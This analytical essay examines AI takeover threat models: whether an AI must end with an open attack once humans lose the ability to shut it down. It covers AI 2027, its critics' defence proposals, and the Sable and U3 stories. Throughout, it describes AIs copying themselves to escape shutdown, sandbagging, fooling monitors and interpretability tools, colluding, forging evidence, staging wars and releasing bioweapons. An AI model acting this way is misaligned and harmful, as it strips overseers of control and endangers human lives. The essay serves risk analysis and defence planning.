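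The AIs could then build up weapons and human allies until governments hesitated to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. By then, people might know that the AIs wanted independence and had done some unethical things, but not how dangerous they were. Running only a few AIs would not necessarily prevent this. A single AI could hack into some servers, copy itself and recruit a few helpers, who would look like ordinary customers renting computers for automated trading. With so few other AIs running, it would have little competition for computing power.

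Karnofsky expects the AIs to attack eventually, but by then people would already have lost the ability to shut them down, either when someone signed a lease or when a company believed a false report about its own servers. The attack would have other purposes, such as defeating people's armies and taking the resources they still controlled. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports the prediction of a violent end but counts against the premise that an AI has to attack people to become safe from shutdown.

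### Destruction

The most direct way to end people's ability to shut down a rogue AI is to destroy the switches or to kill or incapacitate the people who could use them. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of an AI that hacks humanoid robots, of the kind companies are developing for factories and homes, and uses them to spread a mixture of biological weapons. Once human resistance is broken, the AI can rebuild the infrastructure it needs at its own pace. This is plainly a strike, and it leaves any survivors unable to shut the AI down, however determined they are.

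People would almost certainly notice such an attack, but they might not know who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need, because it would shape the international response. Officials who blamed a foreign government might retaliate against that country and leave the AI running. The premise that people would recognise the attack as an AI's is therefore not always true, even when the attack destroys their ability to stop the AI.

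### Copies beyond reach

An AI can make an off switch useless without tampering with it, by copying itself to other computers. Engineers can still turn off the original, but the copies keep running, so people can no longer stop the AI even if they are willing to. The copying can stay hidden for as long as the copies avoid attention, and it doesn't have to harm anyone.

*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a report in the Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan, describes a Californian proposal to let the state issue binding shutdown orders, which would stay in force while companies appealed. The state report behind the proposal acknowledges that it is difficult to disable models already running on independent outside servers. It recommends that independent experts regularly test whether models can resist shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers. Even lawful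 copies may be hard to find. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out that AI runs on phones, laptops and data centres, and that people would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

People can reverse this loss if they find the copies in time. A rented server is as easy to unplug as any other once someone knows what is running on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping a register of advanced chips and giving them software that reports their location and disables them if someone tampers with them. The proposal is meant to stop smuggling, but it could also narrow the search for a hidden AI. It would help less if the AI could run on ordinary devices, or if the owners of the registered chips were working for it.

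### Captured decision-makers

An AI could also leave the switch working and win over whoever gives the order to use it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, one cabinet member would give the government's order after consulting two other officials. An AI would need to persuade only this cabinet member, or the advisers he or she relied on, rather than the public. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is still unclear who would operate such switches, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. That uncertainty could help an AI by giving a reluctant official more reasons to wait.

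How well the capture stays hidden depends on the method. Someone who takes bribes or gives in to blackmail knows that something is wrong and might confess. Officials who simply trust the AI, as they do in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, have nothing to confess and may sincerely believe that the warnings are mistaken, especially if the AI helps them assess those warnings.

Even if an AI has captured the officials who would order its shutdown, it can still be shut down. A new minister could give the order, a foreign government could attack the data centre, or an engineer could cut the power without permission. Automatic shutdown, which OpenAI hopes to develop, would reduce the need for a willing official. But shutdown would then depend more on the monitor, and Ngo and colleagues warn that AIs might secretly collude if people used one copy of a model to supervise another.

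### Dependence

An AI may also avoid shutdown because people depend on it too much to turn it off. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a process in which companies that refuse to rely on AI lose business to competitors that do, and armed forces without it become too weak to defend their countries. Managers hand over small tasks, then departments, then supply chains that no person could run. Each decision saves time or money, but together they make shutdown more and more expensive, and people gradually lose the skills needed to take over again.

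Shutting down AI is already disruptive on a smaller scale. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that work relying on a model could stop overnight if the model suddenly became unavailable. Lieu's bill is meant to reduce this disruption by allowing officials to restrict a system before they shut it down completely. Businesses can reduce it further by planning how to work without a particular model.

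Everyone can see that dependence is growing, but they may not know that an AI is encouraging it or what the AI intends to do. There may be no hostile AI, since competition alone can make people more dependent, a possibility known as gradual disempowerment. At first, dependence weakens only the will to carry out a shutdown. A government might refuse to shut down its hospitals and ports because of a suspicion, but do so at once if it had proof that the AI intended to kill everyone. Later, if a shutdown would itself kill huge numbers of people, the government has also lost the practical ability to carry it out.

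Someone who thinks a covert takeover must end in an open strike could reply that an AI is never secure if it is protected only by people's unwillingness to shut it down. A leak or an election could change their minds, so the AI would still want to remove their ability to do so. This is a good reason to expect the AI to keep seeking more security, but it could do that quietly. While officials trusted it or feared the damage a shutdown would cause, it could place copies of itself abroad or recommend that they scrap the manual controls to save money. A failed open attack would give people the proof they needed to accept that damage and shut it down.

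## AI 2027: a trusted AI, a final biological attack, and the dispute over defences

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, follows an AI almost month by month as it quietly erodes people's ability to shut it down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author, and he wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario splits into two endings when a committee votes on whether to keep relying on a suspect AI. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee stops relying on it. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, and the AI eventually commits a massacre, even though it should have little left to attack by then.

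*AI 2027* is meant as a forecast of the broad course of events, and many of its details are meant as illustration. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, Lifland explained that he and his co-authors chose what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned (have goals its makers did not intend), but then had to fill in particulars they knew were unlikely. He recalled giving the AI's exact goals perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance. He also said that once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, the outcome is "overdetermined", and that the biological attack is just the mechanism they picked. It is therefore fair to ask whether the story needs the attack.

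### Who could stop whom

In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up AI research. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is a few months behind, helped by a stolen model. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any person and runs as 300,000 copies, each at about 50 times human thinking speed. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks. A small part aimed at honesty but could seldom distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. Agent-4 ends up with the goals of continuing its research and gaining influence, and it treats the company's rules as a nuisance.

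At this stage people can stop Agent-4 easily. It runs in OpenBrain's own data centres, and the company and the government have already agreed to an emergency shutdown system for them. Agent-4 does not try to escape. In a note, the AI Futures Project explains that people might eventually notice an escape, and that the AI would then lose more than it had gained by escaping. If it stays where it is and behaves well, it will get to design its successor.

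Agent-4 still gives itself away. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's workings improves its performance on some alignment research, as if Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing that work badly. Agent-4 had foreseen this kind of test and underperformed on some unrelated tasks to disguise the pattern, but it guessed wrong about which tasks the testers would use for comparison. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover that its work does not call for.

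The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, so two switched votes would have reversed the decision.

After the vote, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 around the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. It does most of this work openly, because research into making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 looks very much like research into making it loyal to OpenBrain's rules. People can still read all the code, but they can't understand it. Agent-5 is cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, so the company finds it hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent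 monitor and leaves most of the monitoring to the outmatched Agent-2. Agent-5 also builds a tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test, then wrongly reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless, so the overseers can still shut Agent-5 down but have lost their best way of learning that they should.

By December 2027 Agent-5 is advising cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress. AI 2027 deliberately does not give it the power to talk anyone into anything. Instead, it lobbies, trades favours and offers better advice than anyone else, and its users come to dread losing it. It might be able to stage an open coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it prefers to keep gaining trust. Another note by the AI Futures Project explains that Agent-5 would lose almost nothing by waiting a few years. If it acted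 now, people might stop it for good, because they still have greater physical capabilities and nuclear weapons.

During 2028 people lose that physical advantage. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying AI weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones where AI plans the factories, and the American military overcomes its reluctance to take people out of the loop. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. OpenBrain's monitoring no longer works at all, and officials almost always approve what Agent-5 recommends.

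Only the Chinese AI understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. Its goals differ somewhat from Agent-5's, but the two AIs agree to support each other against people. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Governments believe it will look after everyone, but it serves a compromise between the two misaligned AIs' goals. Most diseases are cured, poverty ends, and most people live on a luxurious basic income. Everyone knows the AIs could overpower them, but they grow more trusting with every week that passes without an attack.

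By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live, and for about three months it builds around the residents. Then it finds them too much of an obstacle, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

### Whether the attack completes the takeover

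AI 2027 dates the loss of control to before the attack, describing December 2027 as "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their own future. If so, the attack comes about two and a half years after humans lose that chance.

There is a case for a later date, because at the start of 2028 Agent-5 had no robot army, and factories and power stations still needed people. A president who learned the truth could have sent soldiers to the data centres, but was unlikely to learn it or believe it. In its summary of the race ending, the AI Futures Project describes a government so captured by the AI that it is "very unlikely to shut it down", which concerns officials' willingness to act rather than their ability. It also writes there that everything seems to go well until the AIs have enough "hard power" to disempower humanity, which fits 2028 or 2029 better.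 Most likely, capture had made resistance improbable by the end of 2027, and robots and weapons had made it hopeless by late 2029. Even the later date is about half a year before the attack.

By 2030, people have little power left for the attack to remove. Consensus-1 has just easily obtained permission to expand, so people probably impede it by taking up space rather than by opposing it. AI 2027 adds that most people would not even resist, because the AI has so thoroughly captured their political institutions. Lifland's account to AXRP supports this reading. He said that by 2030 the AIs are "basically functionally controlling everything", even if people still formally approve some decisions. He added that the AIs are in no hurry, and first make sure that they could almost certainly survive on their own. Waiting addresses AI Impacts' objection that an AI might doom itself by killing the people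 who keep its power stations running.

Some of the wording, however, suggests that Consensus-1 has not yet won when it attacks. AI 2027 describes the attack under the heading "Takeover", calls it a "betrayal", and explains that Consensus-1 waits because more power improves its chance of success. If it had already won, it could not improve that chance. Consensus-1 also keeps the attack secret until people can no longer respond, which would be pointless if they were already completely powerless. Perhaps it still sees a small risk, such as a mutiny by a crew with nuclear weapons, but secrecy takes so little effort that even a tiny risk would justify it.

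The attack completes the takeover only by eliminating the AI's already very small chance of losing. People might recognise the attack in the hours before they died, but they would no longer control any army or off switch. The covert takeover in *AI 2027* therefore doesn't depend on the strike that ends it.

### Buterin's case for better defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the AI wins too easily in AI 2027. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's July 2025 essay and answered it point by point, and other researchers joined the discussion. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Since medicine in the scenario can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, he argues, people should be much harder to kill with a disease. He leaves aside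 how soon superhuman AI will arrive and whether it would be dangerous by default.

He makes rough guesses at how much three measures could reduce the spread of an airborne disease:

- Ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light would cut transmission to a quarter.
- Tests that told people within hours that they were infected would let them isolate, which would cut it to a third.
- A simple general boost to the immune defences of the airways would cut it by a factor of 1.5.

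If the measures work independently, their effects multiply:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

This is near the top of Buterin's estimate of a 10- to 20-fold reduction. The size of the reduction matters because an outbreak shrinks and dies out if R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune, is below 1. Buterin claims his measures would push R0 below 1 for every existing airborne disease, even measles.

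Epidemiologists usually put the R0 of measles at 12 to 18. A tenfold reduction would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, so measles would keep spreading. An 18-fold reduction would bring it down to between about 0.7 and 1, which is only just enough to stop the spread. Buterin's claim about measles therefore holds only towards the top of his range, though a tenfold reduction would be more than enough for most other diseases. An AI would also design its weapon with the defences in mind, so their success against natural diseases is only a rough guide to how well they would work against that weapon.

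The estimate also assumes that nearly everyone adopts the measures. If only half of all transmission happened in places with clean air, the other half would continue as before. Clean air would then cut the total by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, and the combined reduction would be about sevenfold. Buterin concedes that many of his measures look unrealistic in today's slow-moving world, but says the world of *AI 2027* moves faster. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters into buildings.

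Buterin also expects sensors that can detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment, which would make it hard for a new disease to reach most of the world unnoticed. By 2030, he even expects a wearable device that makes and injects treatments on the spot. He admits that his arguments about disease do not cover the scenario's tiny killer drones, though he doubts that drones could win so suddenly. He still thinks an all-out biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, whatever people did.

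For the defences to protect more than a small group of enthusiasts, Buterin sets three preconditions:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, are in charge of physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control all of them.
2. Consensus-1 cannot hack everyone else's defences and disable them at once.
3. Consensus-1 does not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

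He thinks security may or may not be under local control. Governments might all depend on one supplier, or they might choose a mixture of local and open-source technology.

Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most experts. If only attackers can use an AI, he expects it to find many flaws at first. But if developers have equally good tools, they can find the flaws before they release the software. He supports this with a downward trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but the figures come from a survey by an AI research tool, so they are weak evidence. His better argument starts from the scenario's own assumptions. If a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence is much less powerful than "AI 2027" assumes.

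Buterin wants people to have their own AIs to help them resist persuasion. These AIs would run on their users' devices and be loyal to them. Someone listening to a superintelligent persuader would then have a slightly less intelligent AI to help analyse what it said. He thinks it may be enough for politicians, civil servants and some programmers to have this help, since they make the most important decisions.

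In *AI 2027*, Buterin's preconditions about local security and public information fail well before the attack. AIs have already captured governments and the media and are deep inside the armed forces, so Consensus-1 already runs the defences it would otherwise have to hack. Buterin criticises the final attack, but his preconditions would hold only if 2028 and 2029 had gone differently. His defences work only if people, or AIs loyal to them, still control part of the police, the software and the news, in which case the takeover would not yet be complete.

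### Who would build the defences

Abram Demski, who researches AI alignment, read Buterin as accepting the scenario up to the killing, then doubting each weapon in turn. Demski expects a misaligned superintelligence to find a better method than any people can think of, so showing that one weapon might fail proves little. Like Yudkowsky in his lower-bound argument, Demski assumes that some plan would work.

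Demski's reply about who makes the defences does not depend on that assumption. In the scenario, AIs develop the advanced technology, and all the best AIs belong to one coalition. If air filters or wearable devices would hinder a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent them or produce poor versions.

Kokotajlo agrees, and would expect the wearable device to exist if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones. But in the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Some university or small company might work out how to align a human-level AI in 2028, but by then it would be too late, and Agent-5 might hinder the work with regulation and distractions. He also asks where Buterin's loyal analyst would come from, since DeepCent's AI is misaligned too and American leaders would not trust a Chinese analyst anyway. He imagines that the leading companies absorb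 or crush their competitors during 2028, although the race ending does not state this explicitly.

Tom Davidson, another researcher, doubts that an AI could hold back inventions so safely. If people noticed that it had missed an idea it should have had, they could train it to stop holding back, which might also remove its misalignment. He suggests a test in which OpenBrain asks an early model for the 50 most promising ways to protect people and separately asks human experts for theirs. An excellent idea on the experts' list but not the AI's would be evidence that the AI was holding back. However, the test can only reveal omissions that the experts can spot. If an AI expected the test, it could list every idea the experts were likely to have and then do the important projects badly.

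Kokotajlo thinks such sabotage would be easy to hide, and compares it with OpenAI's behaviour today. If the company's leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrated power, he argues, they would be developing rules to restrain companies like their own and lobbying to make those rules compulsory. They are not, yet few people take this as proof of bad intentions, because there is no strong consensus that they should do so. Consensus-1 could likewise fund showy defensive projects and omit those that would stop it.

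Lukas Finnveden, who also studies AI takeover, replied that OpenBrain has much more power over its AIs than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. He suggested comparing it instead to the American government and most of civil society pressing OpenAI together, which he thinks would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo agreed for a company whose staff all distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining one where the leaders trusted it and only a few junior employees had doubts.

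The disagreement is therefore mostly about how suspicious people would be. In the scenario, the committee has already voted to keep Agent-4 after seeing signs that it sabotaged its research. The same people seem unlikely to be more alarmed by an air filter that works less well than expected.

Lifland pointed out another difficulty for the AIs. People in 2028 might not need to build a trustworthy AI if they could find a reliable way to check whether an AI was trustworthy. Agent-4 would probably have needed such a method to check Agent-5, and the AIs would have to keep people from discovering it for a long time. Lifland thinks that superintelligences could probably manage this, but that having to do so might seriously constrain AIs only somewhat better than people.

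### Whether misaligned AIs would stick together

Buterin is counting on the second-strongest AI to help people. Kokotajlo accepts that a rival company with an aligned AI could prepare for any particular weapon, but fears it would lose if it were six months behind. Davidson answers that a six-month lag matters little if building new infrastructure and the takeover itself both take years. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the lead. Even then, at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of alignment to delay a company by more than three months.

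His group, the AI Futures Project, has since explored a closer race in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain going into 2027. OpenBrain again discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned, but this time Agent-4 does not simply accept being shut down. An open conflict might therefore start because people discovered that an AI was misaligned while they still had some chance of winning.

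If all the leading AIs are misaligned, having more of them may not help. Finnveden expects they would be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils, much as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*. Demski adds that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data.

Davidson asks why an AI would side with other AIs rather than with people. A single informer could expose all the others, and people could offer it a reward. They could back that offer with legal institutions they want to preserve, whereas AIs plotting a coup have shown one another that they lie and break the law. Davidson compares the plotters to revolutionaries who turn on each other once they have destroyed the rule of law.

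Finnveden favours offering AIs such deals but doubts that this would reliably prevent a takeover. Even if people could save themselves by promising AIs a large share of all future resources, he thinks it less than 50 percent likely that people would do so. He also expects that people would at some point be unable to judge which AIs were telling the truth about the others. Davidson grants that superintelligences would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, while people might not. But he notes that an AI with modest wants might accept much less, and that a few people could make the offer without the agreement of all humanity.

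In the slowdown ending, the United States makes a deal of this kind with China's AI, which is misaligned there too, giving it some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. But the Americans have a more powerful superintelligence on their side. People in the race ending have no comparable help in checking whether the other party intends to keep its word.

### Deterrence when an attack might partly fail

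Buterin argues that his proposed defences could be useful even if they couldn't win a war, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that was very likely to fail at least partly.

Some invented values show how this could work. Suppose total victory is worth 100 to the AI, carrying on quietly is worth 90, and a failed attack is worth 10, because the survivors would destroy much of what it has. If its chance of success is *p*, it gains by attacking only if

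100*p* + 10(1 − *p*) > 90

which means that *p* must be above about 89 percent. If carrying on quietly were worth only 50, a 45 percent chance would be enough. An AI that already has most of what it wants therefore needs to be much surer of success.

However, this deterrence works only if a failed attack would leave the AI much worse off. If the AI controlled the armies and factories, the survivors might be able to do little but hide. If failure would still leave it with an outcome worth 85, and carrying on quietly was worth 90, it would attack with any chance of success above one in three. Defences that only keep people alive therefore deter it much less than defences that also let them fight back.

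Kokotajlo similarly accepts that Buterin's preconditions could prevent a single knockout blow, but not that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning the war that followed. Even if France had a power grid that a superintelligence couldn't hack, it would still have to defeat the robots and drones that the world's two largest economies had built.

Finnveden thinks Buterin's precondition about local security is meant to address this, because Consensus-1 might then not control all the armed forces, even within the United States. He doubts that police AIs could resist a national military, but suggests that the military might use AIs from different companies in different units. This would help only if those AIs did not collude. Kokotajlo agrees that the United States could arm itself in a way that would withstand betrayal by all of OpenBrain's AIs. He expects that it wouldn't, because doing so would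 slow it down relative to China and its leaders would already trust those AIs.

Kokotajlo concedes that the real ending would probably be less clean than the one in the scenario, which he and his co-authors had to keep simple and short. He can imagine "something more like a messy war" than a single decapitating strike. He still considers this grim, because the AI would be more skilled and in a stronger position. A messy war would at least be overt, so people would have time to work out who was attacking them and fight back, although in his view they would probably lose.

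Deterring a biological attack might save billions of lives but still leave the AI in control. In AI 2027, the risk of failure deters Agent-5 from an open coup in December 2027, so it keeps making itself useful until nobody can stop it. Similarly, if good defences made a biological attack too risky in 2030, Consensus-1 would still control the factories, the weapons and most of what governments did. It might leave people where they were, or it might keep building around them. AI 2027 mentions that the robot economy is growing too fast to avoid pollution, so people could die even without an attack. Consensus-1 could also wait until it had a weapon that the defences would not stop.

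One test of whether a defence would protect people's control as well as their lives is whether it would help them shut the AI down. Air filters would not, but armed forces that did not depend on the leading AI might, and so might an independent analyst that warned a minister in time. Buterin wants both defences that protect lives and defences that protect control, and he opposes letting one AI dominate the world even if its makers believe it is aligned. But his estimate of an 18-fold cut in transmission concerns only how many people would survive.

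### How the forecasts have changed

Buterin's defences would take time to build, and he and Kokotajlo agree that his arguments are stronger the later superhuman AI arrives. When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that could do all the coding of a leading company's best engineer was 2030. In July 2025 the group moved its median forecast a year and a half later.

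The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly again. It estimated that AI was advancing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent in early 2028. These forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they do not allow for a government slowdown. Some political events have differed from the scenario. In it, China begins merging its AI projects in mid-2026, but the group thinks it would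 probably have heard if this had happened. But if the technical forecasts are right and nobody slows development, there will be only a little more time to build Buterin's defences than the scenario allowed.

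## Two 2025 stories in which the attack is disguised

In *AI 2027*, the AI starts killing people only when they can hardly resist. In two other stories from 2025, the violence comes earlier, while people still run the power stations and command the armies, so the AI has to hide its part in it. One is the story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The other is *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* by Joshua Clymer, who calls it his "worst nightmare" rather than a prediction. Clymer is a technical AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*.

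### Sable and the disease only it can treat

An AI company called Galvanic trains a model named Sable and lets it work on hard mathematical problems for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs (AI chips). According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book, Sable's way of thinking changes so much during the run that Galvanic's monitors stop recognising thoughts about escape. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, but holds back because a proof would earn it "more attention than it wants", as quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes on a video version of the story.

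Sable also makes sure its plans survive the next round of training. Galvanic then releases it to corporate customers, and a stolen copy begins running on 2,000 GPUs that nobody monitors. Sable is not yet a superintelligence, and it can't safely make itself much smarter because it doesn't know how to give a smarter version the same goals. Instead, it secretly replaces Galvanic's next public model, Sable-mini, with one of its own design. Over the next five months, its copies earn and steal money, befriend lonely people, influence lobbyists, gain access to biological laboratories and sabotage rival AI companies.

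Sable cannot reach some military AI laboratories because their networks have no outside connection, and one of them might build a competitor. It wants to weaken people's control before that happens, but Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that it still could not survive without people to maintain the data centres. It therefore designs a disease that lets it choose whom to save.

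The disease escapes from a virology institute in San Francisco, and the authorities arrest a researcher. He claims he was trying to make a beneficial virus and that his AI suggested it, but in the logs the AI repeatedly warns him against the plan. Infected people seem to have a mild cold. About a month later, they develop an average of twelve kinds of cancer. By the time anyone understands this, the virus has spread around the world.

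Existing drugs are scarce and treat only eight of the twelve cancers. Sable-mini can propose a personal cure after analysing a patient's genome for an hour, so people devote every GPU in the world to running it. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers, who were at a conference in San Francisco as the virus began to spread. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. The cancers return, and factories build humanoid robots to replace the dead.

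Before the outbreak, people could have switched off Sable's public copies and searched for the hidden one if they had known about it. Afterwards they could still switch off the public copies, but the sick would then go without treatment. This is the loss of shutdown capacity through dependence, except that violence causes it within months. Sable needs secrecy until it becomes superintelligent, about two and a half years after the outbreak. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the survivors deliberately, though the survivors might instead die as a side effect when waste heat from its reactors boils the oceans.

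### U3: a war, a plague and an ultimatum

Clymer's AI, U3, belongs to the company OpenEye, which stages fake rebellions to see whether copies of U3 will report each other. The test stops working when the copies learn to tell each other when a plot is real. By March 2026 U3 controls the machines in OpenEye's data centres and falsifies the results of safety experiments. Foreign intelligence services have also stolen U3, as it intended, and it runs in Israel, China and Russia. Clymer writes that "humanity has already lost" at this point, before U3 has attacked anyone.

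U3 can't wait for governments to hand over their armies, because rival AIs are becoming stronger and more numerous every day. It sets up biotechnology companies and uses them to develop biological weapons, while their real directors and staff believe they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. But an epidemic would not reach nuclear submarine crews or pilots whose commanders had rushed them into shelters, so U3 first gets other people to use up their weapons.

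U3 plants forged intelligence in Washington and Beijing until each government expects the other to attack. Then it imitates a commander's voice and orders an American warship to strike a Chinese base. The officer on board checks the authentication codes, which match. The American president, as surprised as anyone, decides not to admit a mistake. Within two weeks both countries have fired most of their conventional long-range missiles. U3 had hoped for a nuclear war, but security officials are suspicious about how the fighting began and hold back.

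Fatal illnesses then appear in 30 cities. (Clymer's dates conflict, since he starts the war in July 2026 but dates the epidemic, which follows two weeks later, to June.) Scientists soon report that someone has released several engineered organisms at airports. The United States and China make an emergency treaty against the disease and whoever or whatever is behind it. Meanwhile, U3 opens hidden industrial bases and staffs them with recruits it has protected from infection.

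U3 stops hiding once a fifth of humanity is dead. It contacts heads of state in their shelters and offers vaccines and resistant crops in return for surrender. Russia accepts. The United States and China ignore the offer, launch nuclear missiles at Russian cities, and fire their remaining conventional missiles at suspected U3 bases, many of which are decoys. At first U3 seems to be losing, but its factories keep producing weapons while its enemies run out. By January 2027 only 3 percent of people are alive. U3 eventually houses the survivors in glass domes, where they are comfortable but have no say in anything.

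### What each attack accomplishes

Measured against the four properties of a strike, the violent acts in the two stories differ a good deal:

| Act | Discrete | Overt | Violent | Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable's disease | The release is; the illness lasts for years | No; suspicion falls on a researcher | Yes | Not alone, but it makes people depend on Sable |
| Sable's final expansion | No | Probably | Lethal, perhaps only as a side effect | No; people have already lost |
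| U3's staged war | Yes, about two weeks | No; each country blames the other | Yes | No; nuclear forces survive |
| U3's disease | The release is; the deaths go on for months | People see an attack, but not whose it is | Yes | Very nearly |
| U3's open war | Yes, a campaign of several months | Yes | Yes | Yes |

U3 openly fights opponents who could defeat it and Sable never does, so Clymer's story better supports the claim that a takeover ends in an open strike. But U3 reveals itself by making an offer, because a government can't surrender to an enemy it doesn't know about. U3 wants people's obedience before it has enough robots to do without them. Sable gets the same labour without asking for obedience, because people think they are running a medical programme.

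### What it takes to identify the attacker

To attribute an attack, people must establish that someone caused the harm on purpose, find the person or machine that carried it out, and work out who was directing them. They must then convince those who can respond, in time for a response to make a difference. The investigation into Sable's disease stops at the researcher. He did release the virus, and the logs seem to clear the AI.

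Investigators can't rely on records that the attacker is able to forge. The officer on the American ship followed the correct procedure but still obeyed a forged order. U3 has also prepared false evidence that an outside hacker tampered with it, in case OpenEye discovers how much U3 controls. Even when Claudius, a competing company's AI, correctly warns that U3 is dangerously misaligned, officials disregard the warning because OpenEye's competitors would benefit if OpenEye slowed down.

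If the weapon is unfamiliar, people may not realise they are under attack. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess that a superintelligence would use "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible".

A commenter on Clymer's story objected that people would immediately suspect AI of causing an unexplained pandemic, and that an enraged public would destroy it. This is plausible in a world that already fears AI, as Clymer's does. But people could suspect AI without knowing which system was responsible, and U3 runs in several countries. They could shut down every advanced AI without identifying the one responsible. In the Sable story, though, that would also shut down the only source of new cures, so people would want strong evidence first.

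### Deterrence and defence when nobody knows who attacked

A threat of retaliation deters an attacker only if the attacker expects people to identify it. Say that an AI would gain 10 units of whatever it values by attacking, and would lose 80 if people retaliated. If it were certain that people would identify it, it would expect to lose 70 overall and would not attack. If the chance were one in eight, its expected loss from retaliation would be 80 ÷ 8 = 10, the same as the gain, and at any lower chance the threat would not deter it.

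Retaliation against the wrong party can even reward the attacker. With a 20 percent chance of identification, the AI in this example would expect to lose 16 and gain 10, so it would hold back. If there is also a 50 percent chance that people attack each other instead, which would be worth 20 to the AI, its expected gain rises to 20 and the attack becomes worthwhile. U3 exploits this by getting two countries to fire at each other the missiles that could have destroyed its bases. The faster a country retaliates, the easier it is to use in this way. The security officials who doubt the official account of the war do more good than any threat, because they help keep the war from becoming nuclear.

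Even when people know who attacked them, their retaliation may hit the wrong target. After U3 reveals itself, missiles fall on Russian cities and hurt Russians far more than U3, which has bases on every major continent.

An air filter, by contrast, removes the same particles whoever released them. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, says that his case for defences against disease does not cover the type of organism Clymer uses. Yet many of Clymer's last survivors are alive because they found ways to filter their air. They are starving because the epidemic also destroyed the crops, and stockpiles of food would have helped them whether or not anyone had identified U3. Disease surveillance also works without knowing the source of an attack. Sable's virus causes only a mild illness for a month, and routine surveillance for unfamiliar viruses might have found it weeks before the first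 cancers.

A defence loses this advantage if the attacker runs it. The treatment programme in the Sable story saves lives, but it also gives Sable the world's computing power. Switching Sable-mini off would have done much less harm if laboratories and drug factories could have worked without it.

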